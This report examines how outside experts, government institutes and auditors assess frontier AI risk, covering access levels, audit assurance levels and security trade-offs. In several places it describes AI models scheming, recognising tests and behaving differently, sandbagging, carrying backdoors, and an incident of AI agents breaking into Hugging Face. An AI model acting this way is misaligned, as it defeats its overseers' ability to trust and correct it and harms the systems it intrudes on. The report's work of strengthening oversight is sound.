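# Outside experts, government evaluators and auditors in frontier AI risk assessment: what they add and where they fall short

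## Who assesses frontier AI risk, and where outsiders come in

Frontier AI risk assessment means judging whether the most capable general-purpose AI models could cause severe harm, and whether the precautions around them are good enough. A model might, for example, carry out cyberattacks, act against the wishes of the people running it, or help someone make a biological weapon. The companies that train such models, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

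Frontier AI developers do most of the risk assessment of their own models. A developer typically publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks it tests for, what results trigger safeguards and who decides. Its own employees then run the tests and interpret the results for the executives who approve a release. Those employees know the model best, but their employer earns money when the model is released. Since 2023, a growing number of outsiders have also taken part, and what they can find out depends a good deal on when they get involved.

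### How a developer assesses its own models

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023, describes the core of the process as two stages. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other steps come before and after these stages, and biological weapons can illustrate the whole sequence.

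The developer first names a risk and traces how a model could cause it. The risk must be specific enough to test, for example that the model could help someone with little laboratory training make a pathogen they could not otherwise make. "AI might help terrorists" is too vague. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls this step risk modelling and warns that it often requires highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might take them. Developers have little of that information, so biosecurity specialists and government experts can contribute from the start.

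The next step is to set a threshold, which in the example might be the point at which the model removes a barrier that now stops amateurs. In the long term, the institute aims to attach a set of tests to each threshold and define beforehand which results would count as crossing it. Without that definition, a company can always argue about what a threshold means once the results are in. Outsiders can propose thresholds or criticise the ones a company has drafted.

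Then the developer tests the model. Staff may give it sets of questions or have it carry out tasks with software tools. They may also have experts probe it in long sessions, or compare people who use the model with people who have only internet search. All these methods depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. Outsiders can run the same tests or bring their own.

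If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Outside testers can attack these safeguards as a malicious user would. According to the Forum, such attacks have shown that refusal training often changes a model only superficially, leaving the harmful ability accessible.

The developer must then judge the remaining risk, given what the model can do, how well the safeguards work and who will have access. Some developers explain this judgement and the evidence for it in a risk report, and outsiders can review the reasoning even without access to the model. METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out several such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

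The company decides whether to release a model. The Forum states explicitly that outside assessment can complement internal governance but does not replace it. If an evaluator advises against a release, the company can go ahead anyway unless a law lets a government stop it. The company also decides on internal use, and it can put a model to work on its own research long before any customer sees it. Finally, the developer publishes a risk report or a model report (often called a "system card"), sometimes including a summary of what outsiders found.

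In principle, then, outsiders can contribute at every step short of the decision, but in practice their role has been narrower. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside tests often took place on the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo, itself an evaluator, objects that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, during internal use, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Its main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose well before final-version testing would have begun. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, because it was preparing to work inside developers when it published the argument, but the point about timing still holds.

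### The kinds of outsider

Subject experts, such as virologists and professional hackers, know more about the harm than about the models. They can judge whether an answer that looks alarming to an AI researcher would help a real attacker, and whether one that seems harmless reveals something important.

Government institutes test models, and the two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They can draw on national security knowledge that private evaluators lack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes' pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed.

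Specialist evaluators, most of them non-profits, make up a third group, and each has its own subject:

- METR studies how much AI models can do on their own, including AI research.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from its developers.
- SecureBio works on biological risks and built a widely used test of virology skills.
- Transluce investigates the behaviour of AI agents. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it describes a plan to check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and manipulation.

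Commercial firms have begun assessing frontier models more recently. The consultancy Accenture is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and the security company Irregular assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. Rival developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their public models in 2025. A rival has skills and computing power that most outsiders lack, but it also has a commercial stake in the result, and companies would be especially reluctant to show it their secrets.

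### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use the terms "verification" and "evaluation" loosely, but the difference matters. Brundage and colleagues, a group of more than forty authors from evaluation organisations, universities and think tanks, define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Checking whether a company tested the same version of a model that it released is also verification. Evaluation is broader and covers any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation that runs it. Measuring how much a model would help a novice in a virology laboratory is one example.

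In a frontier AI audit, as the group defines it, a third party uses deep and secure access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Few existing assessments meet this definition. In January 2026, the group found that most third-party work still relied on public information and publicly available products.

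There are also no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, as the Forum acknowledges, so results from different assessors are hard to compare. For similar reasons, the AI Security Institute wrote before February 2025 that the science was too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. Testing methods have advanced since then, but AI auditors still have no agreed standards like the accounting rules financial auditors use.

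### What outside assessment is for

The Frontier Model Forum sorts third-party assessments into three categories by function. These categories are useful because they separate outsiders who check a developer's conclusions from those who help produce them.

Confirmation means examining the developer's own work. Assessors may re-run its tests, ask whether those tests measure what they are supposed to measure, or check whether the results support the conclusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review of this kind for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI tried retraining the model for biological and cyber attacks, as a malicious user might, and spent several weeks taking outside assessors through its methods and results. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which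 recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. It chose a review over independent experiments because few organisations outside the large developers could run retraining on that scale. That is a fair reason, but it left the assessors dependent on the experiments that OpenAI had chosen to run.

When the aim is robustness, outsiders use their own methods so that a flaw in the developer's tests does not carry over into theirs. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR measured how long a task the model could complete by itself. OpenAI's outside evidence also included SecureBio's virology test. Groups working on biology and cybersecurity tried the model with and without its safeguards. Several others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and look there for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The Forum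 also counts attacks on safeguards as robustness work.

Supplementation fills gaps in the developer's own team. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The specialists scored how useful its guidance would be to an expert like themselves and to a novice, and OpenAI used the scores in its decision about deployment. This tested OpenAI's claims about novices to some extent, so supplementation can overlap with checking a developer's safety claims. But the Forum describes supplementation as less about evaluating those claims than about adding expertise or capacity. A model report that lists many outside experts may therefore describe very little independent checking.

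The Forum's account comes from the developers themselves. Its member companies choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they may investigate, and the report recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. The disputes of 2026 have largely been about this arrangement.

### From GPT-4 to embedded evaluators

OpenAI says it has supported independent testing since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023 after giving outside groups access to early versions. One of those groups later became METR.

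The British institute began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States also announced its own institute in November 2023, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Within about a year of starting work, the British institute had tested several models before release and agreed to conduct joint tests with its American counterpart.

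At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that governments have a significant role in setting risk thresholds, according to the AI Security Institute. Sixteen companies separately signed voluntary commitments there to publish safety frameworks and define the level of risk they would consider intolerable.

The largest change came in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and several lesser incidents at other companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on every frontier developer to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company on a continuing basis with access like that of employees. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to taking them in whether or not other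 developers did. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*): controls on the models, an internal team to check that they work, an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and a board committee to oversee the other three. Because the third layer allows either an auditor or an evaluator, a company could meet it with a full audit or with something much less thorough.

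Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later, with much of the underlying evidence removed at Anthropic's request. OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months, while Transluce agreed to six weeks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Amodei returned to the subject that same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), this time proposing that legislation cover testing,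 auditing and embedded evaluators.

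## Why an outside check should help, and how much access it needs

The commitments that developers made in autumn 2026 assume that outside assessment makes frontier AI safer. Four separate arguments support this assumption, but they do not all support using the same kind of outsider. All four depend on access, because an evaluator who sees very little of a model or a company cannot say much about it.

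### Four arguments for outside assessment

The most familiar argument for an outside check is that the developer has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether a model is safe enough to release and also profits from the release. Brundage and colleagues warn that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. An outside evaluator who earns nothing from the launch has less reason to give in to that pressure.

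Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. The charity of an investor in the company funds the new organisation. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, but according to Bak-Coleman they do not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers.

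The man in the example also worries that the company will not invite him back if his report is unfavourable. Even an evaluator with no family or financial ties to the company can face that pressure. One reader of Gabriel Alfour's essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argued that staff will unavoidably move between companies and evaluators when expertise is so rare, but thought the fear of losing access was a much better criticism. Conflicts of interest are therefore a reason to use outsiders whom the developer cannot punish for a bad result, but few current evaluators are in that position.

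People who work closely together also tend to make the same mistakes. One form of this is groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. An outsider with different habits and tests may notice what the team has missed. Evaluators who work with several developers can also recognise a problem at one company that they have already seen at another.

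An outside check helps only to the extent that outsiders make different mistakes from the developer. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests. They fall back on existing tools such as public benchmarks, which the developer can run just as well. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model able to recognise a test could look harmless during the evaluation and behave differently in use. An outside team running a test similar to the developer's would then get the same false result.

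A third argument is that developers lack some of the expertise they need, especially about weapons and the people who might want them. This is true, but it does little to support independence, because a company can hire a virologist as a consultant without giving up any control over the result. Expertise is also scarce outside the companies. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists to audit frontier AI themselves, which is one reason they prefer private auditors under public supervision. Testing for misuse requires particularly skilled people, because a clean result means little if the testers are less skilled than the likely attackers.

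The last argument is that an outside check helps the customers, investors, insurers and governments who otherwise have to take a developer's word. Some of the evidence for a safety claim, such as the details of a biological threat or the weak points of a safeguard, is too dangerous to publish, but an auditor can examine it in private and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues argue that without such a check, careful companies pay for precautions while careless ones make the same claims at lower cost, and buyers cannot tell them apart.

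In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the research group Redwood Research, uses the term "evidence-laundering", without intending it as an insult, for reports whose conclusions rely on facts they do not state. If a report amounts to "based on private facts, things look ok", readers cannot check it and must trust the auditor instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the auditor deserves more trust, so this argument depends on the one about conflict of interest. Some assessments can avoid the problem by using only evidence available to their readers, but they then leave out whatever the company keeps secret.

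### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a particular dangerous capability. If it does, the developer's tests and the outsider's tests each miss it 30% of the time. Neither set of tests raises false alarms, and the developer deals with everything it finds in its own tests.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance that a danger exists and nobody deals with it | Reduction |
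|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.03 | none |
| Outsider added, errors independent | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.009 | 70% |
| Outsider added, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.195 | 0.0195 | 35% |
| Errors correlated at 0.5, and the company acts on half of what only the outsider finds | 0.0195 + (0.5 × 0.0105) | 0.02475 | 17.5% |

The chance that the developer and the outsider both miss a capability that is present is 0.195. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.105. The outsider misses 30% of dangerous capabilities overall but 65% of those the developer missed (0.195 ÷ 0.3), which are the only ones for which a second check matters.

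In the last row, the outsider alone finds a danger with probability 0.0105 (0.03 minus 0.0195). The company ignores half of these findings, so half of that probability is added back to the total. The benefit has fallen from 70% to 17.5%, although the outsider is as skilled as before. Either making the errors independent or getting the company to act on every finding would double the benefit to 35%.

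All these numbers are invented. The true correlation could be higher or lower, and estimating how often companies act requires the kind of evidence analysed in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* The example also leaves out a possible benefit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer expecting an independent review may invest in better safeguards earlier, which would reduce the danger even if the reviewer found nothing.

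### Could a weak check do harm?

Developers and the public might also become less careful because an outsider is checking. In the last row of the table, the outsider's work removes 17.5% of the unaddressed danger. That gain disappears if the developer tests less carefully and its own miss rate rises from 30% to a little over 36%. If the miss rate rises further, more danger goes unaddressed than with no outsider.

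Readers of the results can make a similar mistake. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the developer and the outsider both report finding nothing. A reader who assumes that their errors are independent will put the remaining chance of a dangerous capability at about 1%, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 2.1%. After the developer's clean result alone it would be 3.2%, so the second check still provides some reassurance, but less than the reader thinks.

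Critics think this is likely to happen in practice. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, or protect AI companies more than people. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, point out that the companies selling AI also help design and promote its evaluations, which serve both as marketing and as evidence about whether to regulate. According to Torchbearer Community's summary in *Evaluating AI Capabilities*, Alfour argues that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them.

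Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, replies that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both obvious mistakes. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to abandon testing, but it doesn't show how far to trust a particular result. To judge that, readers need the evaluator to explain what the work could and could not have detected. Apollo Research made the right to do so publicly a condition of its pilot at OpenAI, and calls this "meta-transparency". A narrow assessment that states its limits is much less likely to mislead people than one that a company can cite as general approval.

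### Producing facts and judging them

"Third-party assessment" covers two jobs that Buck thinks may belong in different organisations. One is producing facts, for example by measuring whether a model can write working attack code or by trying to break into a company's network. The other is judging what a body of evidence, most of it produced by other people, implies about risk. METR and the UK AI Security Institute do the first when they test for dangerous capabilities. METR did the second when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

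Buck expects that when the risks become serious, outsiders will produce only a small part of the relevant facts, and companies will report the rest. A person judging the overall risk will then be several steps away from any single test. Testing and judging overall risk may also require different skills. Someone good at breaking into computer systems has no particular advantage in weighing an argument about a model's hidden aims, and Buck sees little benefit in employing both people in the same organisation. The essay criticises *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, for treating the two jobs as one.

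There is a case for keeping testing and judging closer together. A judge who cannot order new tests depends on the facts the company chooses to produce, as the outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments did. People who have run tests also know how easily one can fail for a mundane reason, such as a badly configured tool that the model could not use. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise, in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for the overall judgement and hires specialists for particular tests. That would meet most of Buck's concern about skills, provided the lead auditor can insist on tests the company doesn't want.

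Separating the jobs also clarifies what each organisation should aim for. Judgements about whole companies are easier to compare than results from specialised tests, and comparison can shame a company into doing better. But a company that expects a poor ranking has less reason to share its secrets, so an assessor who mainly wants to learn how large the risks are may prefer not to rank companies. The assessor must also decide whether to judge current risk or the company's preparation for later risks. Buck notes that current risk may stay low until shortly before it becomes severe, while any verdict on preparation depends on contested predictions about future AI.

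### What each kind of access allows

Evaluators, companies and regulators all say access should be "sufficient" or "appropriate", but often mean different things by these words. Charnock and colleagues divide access into model access, information about the model, and time.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. A developer can make it more useful without exposing the model's internals by supplying the raw chain of thought, versions from several stages of training, or a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse. With these, an evaluator can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that the model lacks one, because nobody can try every input and a better prompt might have revealed the ability. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

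Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internals and change the model in some ways. The evaluator might see the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word, which gives a more precise estimate of its abilities from fewer attempts than counting successes and failures. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the evaluator's own data, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not. If the model still fails at a task after determined attempts to fine-tune it, the evaluator has better grounds for saying that the model cannot do the task.

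White-box access lets evaluators examine everything about a model, including its internal activity as it runs. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare working without it to doing biology without a microscope. They describe methods for tracing a behaviour to the parts of the network that produce it, and for strengthening or weakening an internal representation to see what changes. These methods are attractive when a model may recognise a test, because they do not rely only on what it writes. But most of the evidence for them comes from models that anyone can download. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026.

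Evaluators can interpret a result better when they have more information about the model. The system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer gives the model in advance, may show that the model didn't answer a dangerous question because it was instructed not to. Details of the training data can suggest which abilities to test for, and details of the safeguards can suggest where to attack them. The developer's own test results also help, especially if evaluators can examine them. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which was more useful than no information, but METR could not check the claim. Full transcripts would let an evaluator see whether a low score reflected a real limit in the model's abilities or a poor test.

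Time is often the scarcest of the three. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had had access to it for less than a week. Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days, following the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. With more time, evaluators can build tests for the particular model, fix tests that break and repeat those with unclear results. But the developer may keep changing the model during a longer evaluation, and then release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

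More of one kind of access rarely makes up for too little of another. A complete description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor that only white-box methods could find, and an evaluator with three days cannot read hundreds of pages of internal reports. The exceptions are small. For example, an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities needs fewer attempts, and so less time.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels:

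- AL1 consists of black-box access, basic information and at least 20 business days. It supports "no more than basic assurance", mostly by finding obvious weaknesses, and might suit a minor update.
- AL2 adds grey-box access and a detailed account of the developer's test methods. The evaluator can estimate abilities more reliably and put safeguards under more realistic attack, which might suit a model much more capable than the last.
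- AL3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and more time. It gives the best chance of finding hidden abilities or deliberate underperformance, and might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

They consider AL2 clearly achievable for frontier developers today. By their standard, the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time even for AL1.

### From a model to a whole company

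An evaluator can assess a model correctly but still be wrong about the company that runs it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one. An auditor may examine the company's main public model while the company uses a riskier one internally. The developer may change a filter or connect a new tool after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat completes them in small steps as an agent. Finally, the public product may be well protected while the files containing the model are easy to steal.

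Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far an audit can rule out such errors and how much the auditors have to take on trust. The levels apply to a company's practices as well as its models.

| Level | Length and access | Example of a conclusion | What it cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, some internal documents | No evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
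| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its own release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion among several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
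| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they begin to test that assumption, so they need authority over every system and a way to account for the company's computing power. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

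In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The costs are rough estimates, and the lists of what each level can detect are based on what experts expect, not on measured success rates. Several of them also work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits. The levels still help readers judge an audit report. If auditors say they ruled out deception after three weeks of sending prompts to a model, they are claiming far more than AAL-1 allows.

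### Access is not yet evidence

Giving an evaluator full access to a company's offices and systems does not by itself produce findings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published soon after the companies' pledges, asks how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports widespread doubts about the state of the science.

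Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, offers three questions: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and what evidence connects the two? Suppose a company claims its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and supports this with the model's low score on a written virology exam. The exam measures knowledge, but a novice might mainly need help with troubleshooting in a laboratory, which the exam does not cover. Deeper access to the model would make the exam score more accurate, but the score still would not show whether the model can help with troubleshooting.

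A better approach is to start from the claim and work out which access would test it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) does this for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. A developer, it argues, must be able to make four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
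- The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
- Someone would notice if the model reasoned about it.

To check the first claim, an evaluator would need to see the training tasks and what they rewarded. The evaluator could examine the second by testing the model from outside. For the third, the evaluator would need records of internal use and knowledge of which uses the company failed to record, because the claim is that something never happened and an unrecorded use could contradict it. For the fourth, the evaluator would need the model's full reasoning and a way to test the monitors that read it. A developer that grants access only for the second claim leaves most of its argument unchecked.

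Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded work "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. It proposes starting with how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

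Evaluators also have to decide what to conclude when a company refuses access. If they make their best guess, a company with something to hide benefits from hiding it. If they assume the worst, the company can tell its staff that the evaluators have no idea what is going on. Buck's example is the website AI Lab Watch, which marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. Brundage and colleagues would let AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, with a fair process for settling disputes. Whichever rule evaluators adopt, their reports can list what the company withheld separately from what the evidence showed, so that readers can draw their own conclusions.

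### The security objection

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. An evaluator's account gives attackers another way to steal a model, and a stolen model comes without the safeguards around the public product. Attackers could also learn from an evaluator's notes how to defeat a safeguard. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its design, so even partial access can expose trade secrets. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another. Privacy law and export controls also restrict who may see certain information, and arranging secure access takes skilled staff time.

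Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to sort these dangers by the kind of access that creates them. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and drew on 39 experts, many of whom took part in workshops in late 2025. Google supported the project. In their matrix, a risk is high when the access is a main means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it, and medium when the access makes the attack noticeably easier.

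| Type of access | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading answers | Bypassing safeguards | Model theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, lingering access |
| Reading model internals | Model theft, accidental exposure | Rebuilding the model, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation, stolen credentials |
| Changing model internals | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation, lingering access | Model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials |
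| Configuration, such as system prompts | None | Bypassing safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model, accidental exposure | Tampering, weaponisation, stolen credentials |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Rebuilding the model, bypassing safeguards, stolen credentials |
| Connected tools and systems | Lingering access | Bypassing safeguards |
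| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Model theft, tampering, weaponisation, accidental exposure |

"Rebuilding the model" here means learning enough about its development to make a similar one, and "lingering access" means permissions that stay active after the work ends. "Weaponisation" means using the model to cause real harm.

Even the shallowest access carries some risk, so a company that refuses anything deeper is still exposed. Stolen credentials appear in seven of the eight rows and lingering access in five. The remedies are ordinary: hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically, and checks that they have expired. The ability to change a model's internals carries the greatest risk overall.

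That last rating seems to conflict with the view of Charnock and colleagues, who include fine-tuning in AL2 and think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Much of the disagreement disappears if evaluators fine-tune a separate copy of the model inside a closed environment, as Hurel and colleagues recommend. Tampering is dangerous mainly because it affects everyone who later uses the model, and customers would never use the copy. The copy could still help an attacker who obtained it, so the company would have to guard it closely and delete it afterwards.

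The matrix is a limited guide to decisions. Its ratings are indicative, and some of its threats are hypothetical. Most of its real examples don't involve evaluators, such as the charges against a former Google employee for stealing trade secrets and OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied its models' abilities through ordinary queries. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the complete model soon appeared on a file-sharing network. This was a failure of outside access, but the researchers had the model itself, which very few evaluations require. The matrix also has no column for what each kind of access might reveal, so it can show where a company needs protection but not whether the access is worth the risk.

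Technical safeguards can remove some of the conflict. An evaluator can run white-box methods on the developer's own servers and receive the results without holding a copy of the model. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer chip, could protect both the model and the evaluator's tests. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried software of this kind from the non-profit OpenMined, but as of January 2026 only on small systems not in commercial use.

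Another answer is for evaluators to work on the company's premises. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Eighteen months later, developers were promising to host evaluators. GovAI argues that embedding allows deeper access under stronger security controls, since evaluators use the company's own equipment and its secrets stay in the building. Hosting evaluators still takes staff time, although standard terms and a single person to handle their requests would reduce it.

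Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model to pass, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a workable arrangement has to protect both sides' secrets. An embedded evaluator who runs tests on the company's machines gives up much of that protection. This matters less when the evaluator is reading records and interviewing staff, because there are few questions to leak. For tests that an evaluator hopes to reuse on other models, a sealed environment that the developer cannot observe would be better, once it works at full scale.

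Security is therefore a strong reason not to hand over copies of a model or allow uncontrolled changes to it, but a much weaker reason to refuse evaluators' other requests. Two more weeks of access to a model, or an interview about who approved its release, would reveal few trade secrets. A company that cites security to refuse such requests should be able to say what attack it is worried about.

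## Judgement from outside: setting thresholds and reviewing safety frameworks

Some outside work needs little or no access to a model. Experts can estimate how likely a harm is and how much AI would add to it. Reviewers can read a company's safety framework or test reports and check the reasoning. This work is cheap and hard for a company to block. But experts' estimates can be wrong, and reviewers mostly see what the company has chosen to write down.

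### Capability thresholds and risk tolerance

Setting a capability threshold involves a question of fact and a question of values. The factual question is which capabilities would make a particular harm more likely, and by how much. The value question is how much extra risk people should accept in exchange for the model's benefits. A virologist can help with the facts, but expertise in viruses doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

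A risk tolerance is a value judgement about what probability and size of harm to accept. Companies rarely state one in full. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, read the frameworks of 12 companies for the research organisation SaferAI and found none that combined probability with severity. xAI set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage reached hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company said how likely such harm would have to be for the risk to be unacceptable.

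Most of the companies describe their thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone, compared with what they could do without it. An evaluator may be able to show that a model doubles a novice's chance of success in a laboratory, but whether that is "meaningful" depends on how much risk is too much.

### A worked example

Suppose ten capable groups a year try to start an epidemic, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.001, or 0.01 a year. A model that triples the chance of success raises this to 0.03, so it adds 0.02 successes a year. If each success kills 100,000 people, the model adds an average of 2,000 deaths a year. In most years nobody would die, but about once in fifty years the model's help would lead to 100,000 deaths.

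These figures are invented, and in reality they would have to come from different people:

| Number needed | Value in the example | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable attempts a year | 10 | Intelligence agencies |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds without AI | 0.1% | Biosecurity experts |
| Effect of the model on that chance | Triples it | Evaluators, by comparing people with and without the model |
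| Deaths per success | 100,000 | Experts on epidemics |
| Acceptable number of extra expected deaths a year | 500 | A public authority |

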